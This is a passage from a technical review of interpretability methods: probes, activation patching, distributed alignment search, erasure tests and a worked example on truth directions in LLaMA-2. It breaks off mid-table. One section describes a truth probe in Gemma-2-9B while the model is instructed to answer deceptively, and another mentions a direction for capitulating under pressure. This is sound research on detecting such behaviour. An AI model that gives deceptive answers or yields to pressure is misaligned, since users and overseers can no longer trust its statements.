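Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions, from strongly covariance-corrected to the plain difference of means, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured how well each direction classified texts and how much adding it changed the model's behaviour. Adding a larger vector has a larger effect whatever its direction, so they scaled each vector to change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for changing behaviour was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for classifying was, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

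For sentiment, a direction partway along the range had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the difference of means, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for fitting matched those used for the intervention. The separation was less clear for "unknown", the concept they labelled from the models' answers. They computed all their directions by formula, so the results don't directly cover trained logistic probes.

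Logistic regression did better in Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*. They used 29 grammatical tasks, such as choosing "is" or "are" after "The author near the senators", and Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each direction, they took its value from a sentence with a plural subject, put it into the run on the singular version, and measured the change in the log odds of the two verbs. In the largest model, logistic regression changed the log odds by 3.42, the difference of means by 2.91 and the covariance-corrected direction by only 0.27. Logistic regression had a small lead over the difference of means at every model size. (Marks and Tegmark found the reverse in most of their own interventions.)

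Logistic regression and the difference of means can give nearly the same direction, so the choice between them often matters little. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 when they are identical. For compassion, it averaged 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees. Honest and dishonest texts also overlapped more in Qwen, so the choice of method matters most when the classes are hard to separate.

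A low-scoring probe is still a poor starting point for intervention. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) fitted a direction for giving way under pressure in each of several models, then removed it. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. The score of 0.632 was well above chance, so a probe can be statistically significant but useless for intervention. These three directions came from different models, so differences other than probe quality could also explain the results.

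### Probes that read well and do nothing

The tilt in the two-dimensional case reduced the effect by only a fifth, but with thousands of dimensions the probe's direction can be almost at right angles to one that works. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found this in *Pretty Linear Liars* using regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. They compared ordinary least squares, which minimises only the prediction error, with ridge regression, which adds the penalty λ‖w‖².

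Their explanation starts from the principal components of the hidden states, which are directions whose values do not correlate with one another. The probe's weight on each component is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where *n* is the number of examples. Even a component that has nothing to do with the target will show a small covariance with it by chance. Without a penalty, the formula divides this covariance by the component's variance, so a component that hardly varies can receive a huge weight. With 8,000 examples and a target of standard deviation 1, chance alone typically gives a weight of about 0.01 to an irrelevant component of standard deviation 1, but about 1.1 to one of standard deviation 0.01. A penalty of λ = 10,000 adds 1.25 to the denominator and lowers the second weight to about 0.0001.

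As the ridge penalty grows, the direction of the probe's weights approaches that of the covariance between the hidden states and the target. With two classes, this is the difference-of-means direction. Ridge regression therefore moves the probe from the filter towards the pattern, as in the middle row of the table above.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two models. The first was a toy transformer with four layers, trained to predict sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities and the correct output have exact values. The probes predicted the three probabilities. The second model was Llama-2-7B, on 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. The probes predicted the person's true birth year from the 4,096 activations at the last token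 of the name in layer 8, the layer where interventions worked best.

To test a direction in Llama, they copied the value along it from one person's run into another's, then compared the predicted decade with the first person's decade of birth. In the toy model, they shifted the hidden state until the probe's output matched a chosen set of probabilities, then compared the model's output with the correct output. They fitted ridge probes with about a dozen penalties and kept the one that did best in these interventions. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to fit a direction directly to the intervention's effect. The table gives mean squared errors.

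| Model | Direction | Reading error | Intervention error | Angle from the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | No penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Toy | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Toy | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

In the toy model, the unpenalised probe read the probabilities almost perfectly, but intervening with it hardly changed the output. Nearly 92% of its squared weight lay on a single direction with almost no variance. Ridge regression read the probabilities less accurately but reduced the intervention error about a hundredfold. In Llama, the unpenalised probe's intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Taking the square root of the error gives a typical miss of 3.7 decades for the unpenalised probe, 2.7 for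 ridge and 2.5 for DAS. Ridge was therefore close to the best result available from a single direction, but even that result gave only partial control over the predicted decade.

In Llama, a check on new data would have shown that the unpenalised probe was unreliable. With a fifth of the prompts held out, its reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's stayed at 0.28. The toy model result is more troubling, because the unpenalised probe read held-out sequences ten times as accurately as ridge but was still useless for intervention. A researcher who chose the penalty by reading accuracy would have chosen the wrong probe.

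Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of the intervention. They chose it on the same data they used to report the results, which makes ridge look somewhat better than it is, though hardly enough to explain gaps this large. Both tests also kept the shift to a natural size, and a natural shift is tiny along a direction with almost no variance. The results therefore show that ordinary variation along these directions doesn't matter to the output, but a much larger shift might still have some effect. This may also explain why the covariance-corrected direction did so little in *CausalGym*, which used the same kind of swap.

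Ridge regression doesn't simply pick the direction with the most variance. In Llama, the variance along the best ridge direction was 3.83, while a component with a variance of 25,570 contributed little to the probe. The theory covers regression on continuous quantities, and only one language model was tested, so it is still a plausible guess that the theory extends to logistic probes.

### Fitting a direction by its effect

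Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS applies activation patching to only part of a hidden state. It learns a direction that changes the model's output in the intended way, rather than one that predicts a label.

In its simplest form, DAS starts with a random direction *v* of length 1. The researcher runs the model on a pair of prompts, such as the Toronto and Chicago ones, and replaces only the Chicago run's value along *v*:

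h_new = h_Chicago + (v · h_Toronto − v · h_Chicago) v

If the model should now answer TRUE, the training loss measures how far its output is from TRUE. Gradient descent then adjusts *v* to reduce the loss, while the model's weights stay fixed. After training on many pairs, the researcher tests the direction on new ones. The original method can also replace several directions at once by rotating the hidden state into new coordinates, swapping some of them and rotating back. The researcher must choose how many coordinates to swap, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number during training.

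Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a network of two neurons that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are 1. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of the two. When the network runs on (0, 1) with the first neuron's value copied from a run on (1, 1), its score is −0.26 and it still outputs "false". It would output "true" if that neuron held only the first input. Undoing the rotation before the swap separates the inputs, so swapping the first one changes the output to "true".

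DAS can find structure that a search over individual neurons misses. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. They tested whether the network first determines if each pair matches. Swapping activations along the directions DAS found gave the predicted output up to 100% of the time, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons found by exhaustive search. In *CausalGym*, DAS had 2.4 to 3.4 times the effect of a logistic probe, depending on the model.

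Some of this advantage comes from DAS's ability to impose behaviour on the model. Arora and colleagues also measured how well each method could make the models produce an arbitrary mapping from inputs to outputs, which no natural feature explains. After they adjusted for this, the logistic probe beat DAS in every model of 160 million parameters or more, by 3.79 to 2.48 in the largest. Geiger and colleagues ran a similar check on randomly initialised, untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not manipulate the small networks, but it could manipulate those with a hidden layer orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because they had more random structure to search through.

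Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain one way in which a swap can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. Let *u* be a direction along which the two prompts differ by δ but that no later layer reads. Let *z* be a direction that later layers respond to but along which the two prompts agree. DAS can combine them into v = (u + z)/√2. The prompts differ by δ/√2 along *v*, so the swap adds

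(δ/√2) v = (δ/2) u + (δ/2) z

The second term changes the output, even though neither prompt would have changed *z* by itself. Patching the whole hidden state would not change *z*, so it would have no effect. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task of completing sentences about John and Mary. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem. A patch-then-probe study excludes this extreme case, because patching has already shown that the whole hidden state affects the answer. However, the fitted direction could still owe part of its success to a dormant pathway.

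A successful swap also doesn't establish what the direction represents. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found a part of the hidden state that seemed to encode whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Swaps there worked perfectly, but when they searched inside that part, they could split it almost completely into representations of the two words' identities. The model had apparently stored both words there without yet computing the relation between them.

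DAS also makes a successful intervention less informative, because it trains the direction to change the answer. This is true even when the test prompts are new. A direction trained only to read labels gives stronger evidence if it changes the answer, because nothing in its training required it to. DAS is therefore more useful as a comparison for the probe than as a replacement. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) uses a directly optimised vector in this way, alongside a probe and a difference of means fitted at the same positions. If the optimised vector changes the answer and the probe's direction does not, the problem is probably how the researcher fitted the probe. If neither works, a different probe is unlikely to help, and the researcher should reconsider the hidden state or the assumption that a single direction is enough.

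## Testing whether the model uses the direction the probe found

By this point the researcher has two findings about the same hidden state: patching it changes the model's answer, and a probe can read a property from it. The probe may still read one part of the vector while another part changes the answer. Let *w* be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The difference between the clean and corrupted hidden states then splits into two pieces,

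h_clean − h_corrupted = s w + r

where *s* is how far the two states differ along the probe and *r* is everything else, spread over the other 5,119 dimensions. A full patch adds both pieces at once. If it recovers 0.75 of the gap between the two runs, *s w* might account for all of that or none of it.

Researchers test whether the model uses the probe's direction by adding it to a hidden state, patching along it alone, or deleting it. They usually do this in the states selected by patching, where some change is already known to alter the model's answer.

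### Adding the direction

Marks and Tegmark add just enough of the probe's direction to raise the score of the average false statement to that of the average true one. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states of true and false statements, the vector they add is

θ = [w · (μ₁ − μ₀)] w

They then add θ to the selected states of false statements, or subtract it from those of true ones, and record P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). Let D_true and D_false be the averages of this difference over unmodified true and false statements, and D_shifted the average over false statements after the addition. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is

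NIE = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

Suppose D_false is −0.6 and D_true is 0.7. If adding θ raises the false statements' average to 0.05, the NIE is 0.65 / 1.3 = 0.5. An NIE of 0 means the addition has no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. Marks and Tegmark's values ranged from 0.05 to 1.03. The NIE has the same form as the recovered fraction, but it compares class averages instead of single pairs, so one pair that the model barely distinguishes can't distort it. Because the NIE uses probabilities, a large change in the logits may still have little effect on it when the model is very confident.

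This scaling favours the difference of means, because the length of θ equals the length of μ₁ − μ₀ times the cosine of the angle between μ₁ − μ₀ and the probe's direction. For a logistic probe 60 degrees from μ₁ − μ₀, θ is half as long as it is for the difference of means. A higher NIE can therefore come from a longer θ as well as from a better direction. The residual stream also carries additions forward, so adding θ at several successive layers can produce a total shift several times the natural one.

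A high NIE shows that moving the hidden states along the direction changes the model's answer, but not that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark got sizeable effects even from a direction fitted to separate likely from unlikely text. A low NIE may mean that the model doesn't use the direction, that it can also reach the answer another way, or that the probe was badly fitted.

### Patching only the component along the probe

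Adding θ moves every false statement by the same amount, including those the probe already scores as nearly true. A more precise test takes the value along the probe from a real run and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, call this probe-aligned patching:

h_patched = h_corrupted + (w · h_clean − w · h_corrupted) w

This is the smallest change that gives the corrupted hidden state the clean value along *w*. DAS makes the same swap, but here *w* comes from a probe trained only on labels.

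Wong and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained a probe on school science questions to predict whether each option was correct from the hidden state at the line break after it. Without retraining, the probe also separated right from wrong options perfectly on simple questions about an object's colour, in the middle and late layers.

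For the patching experiments, they paired each prompt with a version that swapped either the labels or the contents of the options, so that the correct answer had a different letter. They could then copy a clean hidden state to the option with the same letter or to the option with the same content. The table gives the recovered fraction, computed from the logit of the clean answer alone.

| Model and change | Copied to the option with the same | Probe direction only | Whole hidden state |
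|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, labels moved | letter | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Llama, labels moved | content | −0.01 | 1.02 |
| Llama, contents moved | letter | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Llama, contents moved | content | −0.28 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, labels moved | letter | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, labels moved | content | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Qwen, contents moved | letter | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Qwen, contents moved | content | 0.00 | 0.71 |

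Suppose the correct answer, "white", is option A in the clean prompt and option B in the corrupted one. Matching by letter copies the value along the direction from option A in the clean prompt, where it is correct, to option A in the corrupted prompt, where it is wrong. The model then shifts back towards answering A, as it should if it uses the direction to track which option is correct. Matching by content copies the value from "white" at A to "white" at B. Because "white" is correct in both prompts, its probe score should be nearly the same in each, so the patch should change little.

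Wong and colleagues conclude that the direction is tied to the letter. The results also fit a simpler account, in which the direction marks an option as correct. On that account, content matching is close to a control that should fail.

In the rows matched by content, copying the whole hidden state recovered between 0.70 and 1.02, while the probe's direction recovered almost nothing or had the opposite effect. Something else in the vector must have moved the answer, perhaps the identity of the letter. A researcher who knew only that the full patch worked and that the probe was accurate would have wrongly credited the probe's direction.

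Wong and colleagues also trained a four-way probe to name the winning option from hidden states after the last option. A four-way probe has several directions, so they swapped all of them together:

h_patched = h_corrupted + P(h_clean − h_corrupted)

where *P* keeps only the part of the difference that lies within the probe's directions. In the middle layers, the probe could already read the winner at the line break after the last option. Yet patching there had a negligible effect, and the recovered fraction rose sharply only at the opening bracket just before the answer letter, where it exceeded 1.

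To find out what information the probe was using, they reassigned the letters without retraining the probe. At the line break, it still identified the winner's position in the list but not its new letter. Near the answer, it identified the new letter. They infer that the model first picks an option and later finds its letter.

The failure at the line break doesn't prove that the model ignores the winner's position there. The model might use a different set of directions for it, or hold the same information at other tokens. Wong and colleagues similarly note that their single-direction patches may be too narrow if a model spreads its evaluation of an option over several dimensions. They also caution against comparing the two sets of results, since one comes from swapping a single direction and the other from swapping several.

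### When a patch works through a dormant direction

A successful one-direction patch can mislead as well, because the direction may owe its effect to a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and their toy network shows each step. It takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values, and outputs *x* again:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

In practice, the output depends only on h₃. The network doesn't use h₁, and h₂ would change the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero. We can patch a run with x = 1 from a run with x = 5 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally.

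1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) in the first run and (5, 0, 5) in the second. Their values along *v* are 1/√2 and 5/√2, and the whole difference comes from h₁.
2. The patch adds this difference along *v*, which means adding (2, 2, 0). Half of the movement goes into h₂, which had been the same in both runs.
3. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Patching h₃ also changes the output to 5, so the output alone can't distinguish the direction the network uses from one it doesn't.

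Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary. They used DAS to find a direction for the order in which the two names first appear, once in the activations inside the layer-8 MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP computes 3,072 activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations cannot affect the MLP's output.

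To detect the illusion, they removed the part of the direction that later computation can't read and patched along what remained. Later computation can read every part of the residual stream, so there they removed the part of the direction that three name-copying attention heads can't read. The table shows the percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

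| Location | Whole vector | Learned direction | Direction without the unread part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | −8% | 47% | 14% |
| Residual stream | 124% | 141% | 128% |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP had a clear effect, although patching all the MLP's activations did slightly worse than no patching. Removing the unread part of the direction eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, the effect remained after the same removal. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

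In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to both the test and the word "illusion". They point out that the direction the toy network does use, (0, 0, 1), fails the same test. Only part of that direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), affects the output. Patching along the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching along that part alone changes it from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect.

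The same arithmetic gives 40% for the illusory direction, so in this network the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Rescaling the remaining part to length 1 restores the full effect for both directions, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the problem worse. The output depends on a single combination of the hidden values, so every direction reduces to the same line once the part that doesn't affect the output is removed. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works in a model where later layers read hundreds of dimensions.

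They argue more broadly that natural inputs produce variation in dimensions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can easily include some of that variation. They see these cases as facts about how a network distributes information. Makelov and colleagues concede that which direction counts as "illusory" in the toy network depends partly on how the network is described, since rotating the hidden values can make the "illusory" direction the faithful one. They reply that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

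Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They note that lowering the probability of a right answer from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components often contribute to one answer, and three with an effect of this size would be enough to flip it. Wu and colleagues also object that a second experiment, on factual recall, trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction may have learned only to return the donor's answer.

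Patching the entire MLP did nothing useful, and the objections to the test don't affect this result because it doesn't depend on splitting the direction. Wu and colleagues also found in their own experiments that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order, while the residual stream carries a good deal. For any one-direction patch, comparing it with a patch of the whole vector is therefore a useful check. If patching the direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole hidden state, the patch may be creating a signal that the model doesn't normally have. One of Wong and colleagues' results for Llama fits this pattern, with 0.75 for the direction and 0.18 for the whole state. They suggest that the rest of the copied vector clashed with its new context, which is plausible, but a dormant direction could produce the same numbers.

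### Deleting the direction

Adding and patching test whether a direction can change the answer. To test whether the model needs it, researchers often delete it by setting the hidden state's value along *w* to zero:

h′ = h − (w · h) w

They usually take a large fall in accuracy to mean that the model depends on the property, and a negligible fall to mean that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the property is still there after the deletion. He illustrates this with a hidden state that holds the same value twice:

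h = (y, y)

Let *y* be 1 for one class and −1 for the other. Suppose the hidden state is (y, y) and the probe uses only the first coordinate, so w = (1, 0). Deleting this direction leaves (0, y). The old probe then outputs zero for every input, but a new probe trained on the modified states can recover *y* perfectly from the second coordinate. If the model's later layers use only the first coordinate, its accuracy collapses. If they use only the second, nothing changes. If they add the two and answer by the sign of the sum, the sum shrinks from 2y to y and the answer stays the same. All three models use *y*, and the modified state still contains *y* in every case.

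This suggests a check that takes little compute, the refit test, which trains a new probe on the hidden states after the deletion. If the new probe does as well as the original, the deletion didn't erase the property. Jiang ran the test on small models with four layers and 128 numbers per hidden state, including transformers and several recurrent designs. Each model learned to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones, how a series of swaps reorders three objects, or how deeply brackets are nested. Five designs, three tasks and four training runs of each combination gave 60 cases. After one deletion, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of them.

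On bracket nesting, the transformer lost nearly a third of its accuracy when the direction was deleted, while the new probe still scored 100%. On the other two tasks, the same kind of deletion lowered the models' accuracy by between 0% and 4.9%. Deletion and patching gave very different results in a pretrained Mamba model (a recurrent alternative to the transformer). At one layer, deleting any single direction barely reduced performance, but patching the whole hidden state recovered 97.5% of the logit gap on the odd-or-even task.

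A large fall in accuracy is still informative about the direction. In the toy case, accuracy collapses only if the later layers read the coordinate that the probe found. Jiang also deleted random directions with about the same variance as the probe's, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.4%, so the damage was specific to the probe's direction. The result supports the claim that the model uses this direction, but not the stronger claim that it couldn't solve the task without the property. A negligible fall supports neither claim, and it is even less informative when the hidden states hardly vary along the direction. In one pretrained model, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, so there was little to delete.

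The result also depends on the type of probe, and Jiang used logistic regression. In the toy case, the difference of means is (2, 2), and deleting that direction leaves (0, 0) for both classes. With two classes, deleting the difference of means always gives both classes the same average hidden state, so the best logistic probe has zero weight on every dimension. A refitted probe may recover a little class information on new data, where the averages differ slightly, but most of the information a logistic probe could use is gone.

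### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

When the refit test shows that a property has survived, the researcher can delete the new probe's direction too, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to combine this repeated erasure with measuring the model's behaviour. They removed grammatical properties from the last hidden states of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

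| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 94% (86%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

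The model clearly uses part of speech, since erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than five. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because erasing them removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much. Phrase starts were easy to decode, but erasing them did not lower accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have used them at an earlier stage. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points, so the result also depends on whether the word is hidden.

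Repeated erasure can remove other properties that correlate with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the erasure had removed more than the relations themselves.

Jiang applied repeated erasure inside running models and reversed most of his single-direction results. He measured the loss in performance on a scale where 1 means that the model is reduced to guessing. On the odd-or-even and reordering tasks, the loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of design and task, while erasing random subspaces of the same size caused a loss of at most 0.04. In one training run of the tenth combination, a new probe performed at chance after erasure but the model's performance did not drop, so that model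 could perform the task without the property at that layer.

Two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, lost 0.71 and 0.89 on the odd-or-even task, compared with less than 0.03 when random subspaces were erased. The losses varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia). The erasure was also incomplete, with only 4 of the 16 pretrained cases reaching chance before the limit of 256 directions, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. Some of the damage may come from other information in those 256 directions, because the random subspaces matched the erased ones in size but not necessarily in variance, and he did not give the labels back as Elazar and colleagues had. On bracket nesting, Pythia lost 0.42 from random removal alone, which makes a clear result much harder to get.

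Repeated erasure tests whether the model needs what linear probes can read at a given point. It can't show that the first probe's direction was the one that mattered, because it removes that direction together with many others. A model might also keep the property in a nonlinear form that no linear probe can detect. (The layer where a property is easiest to read was also not the layer where deleting a direction did the most damage in any of Jiang's pretrained models.)

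### Splitting the direction into features

Even a direction that passes these tests may be a mixture of parts the model uses and parts it ignores. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

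Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active in a given text. The probe's score then splits into one contribution per feature, fᵢ(w · dᵢ).

They studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked the dictionary's 16,384 features by alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, and separately by how strongly the gradient linked each feature to the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

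| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is, and even a perfectly aligned feature has little effect if it is almost never active. The set in the first row was therefore chosen by both alignment and activity. It shared only 3 features with the 16 most aligned and changed nearly three times as many answers as they did, so the probe did contain useful information about which features matter.

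Deleting the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers. Tiwari and colleagues say the 16 features high in both rankings recover two-thirds of this effect. The comparison is approximate, because removing a feature also removes the part of it that lies outside the probe's direction. That may be why removing 54 such features changed 26.9% of answers, more than deleting the direction did.

The changed answers were not more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way, so the features seem to push the model towards saying "True" whether or not a statement is true. On held-out data, the features high in both rankings also had a smaller advantage over aligned features outside the other ranking, at 12.2% against 8.5%. These results come from one layer of one model, and the autoencoder reproduces its hidden states imperfectly.

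Tiwari and colleagues left logistic regression out of the main analysis because the features it ranked as most important depended too much on the penalty. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every setting they tried. But when they compared the 30 most important features of an unpenalised probe with those of a heavily penalised one, only 7% of the combined set appeared in both. Two probes that classify almost equally well can therefore differ greatly in which features rank as important.

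## A full example: truth and falsehood in LLaMA-2

Earlier truth probes had failed on statements containing "not", so Marks and Tegmark asked whether language models represent truth itself or only features that correlate with it. They studied three of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). These models are now several generations old, and later research has narrowed the conclusions, but the study is still a useful example because it applied patching, probing and intervention to a single question.

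### Why the end of the statement

Marks and Tegmark used the Chicago and Toronto prompts for the patching step and recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) after each swap. This equals the difference between the two tokens' logits, because each log probability is the token's logit minus the same normalizing term.

In the 13B model, the influential hidden states were at the city's name, the last word and full stop of the statement, and the end of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark chose the end of the statement because the city's name comes before the country and the end of the prompt already holds the answer. They probed the full stop at layer 15, the last influential layer, because they expected it to hold the model's most developed representation of truth.

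Marks and Tegmark call this gathering of a sentence's information over its final punctuation "summarisation". They note that Tigges and colleagues (2023) saw the same pattern in a study of sentiment. The 7B and 13B models showed it for statements about both cities and Spanish vocabulary, but the 70B model showed it only for cities. A researcher who moves to a larger model or another kind of sentence therefore has to run the patching step again.

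### Statements that separate truth from likelihood

For probing, Marks and Tegmark dropped the labelled examples and ran each statement alone. Language models learn to predict text, so a probe might detect only how likely a statement is as a piece of text, and the statements had to rule this out. "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and likely, but with negation, the more likely statement can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the 70B model assigns to it.

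| Dataset | Example | Statements | Correlation of truth with likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. | 1,496 | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in France. | 1,496 | −0.63 |
| Translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | 354 | 0.95 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | 354 | −0.89 |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | 1,980 | near 0 |
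| Smaller than | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | 1,980 | near 0 |

Marks and Tegmark also chose the wrong countries for false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so a probe could not score well by learning that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true. They built 1,500 more statements by joining two city statements with "and". Each half was independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the whole statement was true half the time. Another 1,500 used "or". They also used three collections from other researchers, with between 1,200 and 31,960 statements each, which contained messier and sometimes ambiguous claims.

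The last dataset was a control with no true or false statements. LLaMA-13B, an earlier model, generated 10,000 passages of ordinary text, each ending with either its most probable next token or its 100th most probable. A direction fitted to this dataset should capture how likely the text is, but not whether it is true.

### How negation can reverse a direction

Marks and Tegmark first plotted the hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed separate clusters within each of these datasets, but the direction separating the clusters differed between some datasets. In early layers of the 13B model, the direction from false to true for plain city statements was opposite to the one for negated city statements. By layer 12 the two directions were roughly at right angles, and in later layers they aligned.

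They suggest that the model represents both truth and a simpler feature, such as how closely the city and country are associated. A small calculation shows how this could produce the pattern. Let *T* and *A* be perpendicular directions for truth and association, and let *t* and *a* each be 1 or −1:

h = tT + aA

In plain statements, a close association makes the statement true, so a = t and the difference of means is 2(T + A). In negated statements, it makes the statement false, so a = −t and the difference of means is 2(T − A). The cosine similarity between these two directions is

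(‖T‖² − ‖A‖²) / (‖T‖² + ‖A‖²)

This value is close to −1 when association is much stronger than truth, 0 when the two are equally strong, and close to 1 when truth is much stronger. A model that computes association early and truth later would go through the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw. If the researcher fits one direction to equal numbers of plain and negated statements, association cancels and the difference of means is 2T, which is a good reason to train on statements together with their opposites.

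### Transfer from one topic to another

Marks and Tegmark fitted probes by logistic regression, difference of means and contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS searches for a direction that pushes a statement and its negation far apart, and it needs no truth labels. They trained each probe on 80% of one dataset, or of a dataset and its opposite, and tested it on all the others.

In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons, both "larger" and "smaller", labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, regardless of the method used to fit them. Number comparisons and Spanish translations have little in common besides being true or false, so this is good evidence that the probes had learned more than the size of numbers. Adding opposites to the training data usually helped. When the probes were trained on cities, most of the gain was on negated translations.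 When they were trained on numbers, the gain can't have come from learning the word "not", which appears in neither the "larger" nor the "smaller" set, so the cancellation described above is a more plausible reason.

Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did well on translations, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide. They did worse than chance on datasets where likelihood and truth are negatively correlated. Likelihood therefore can't explain what the truth probes detected.

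### Shifting the selected states

For the intervention, Marks and Tegmark again used Spanish translations, this time with two labelled examples in the prompt. They shifted all the hidden states in the end-of-statement group along each direction and computed the normalised indirect effect, where 1 means a complete switch between false and true. None of the directions had been fitted to translations. The table gives the effects in the 13B model.

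| Direction fitted on | Difference of means, false to true | Difference of means, true to false | Logistic regression, false to true | Logistic regression, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
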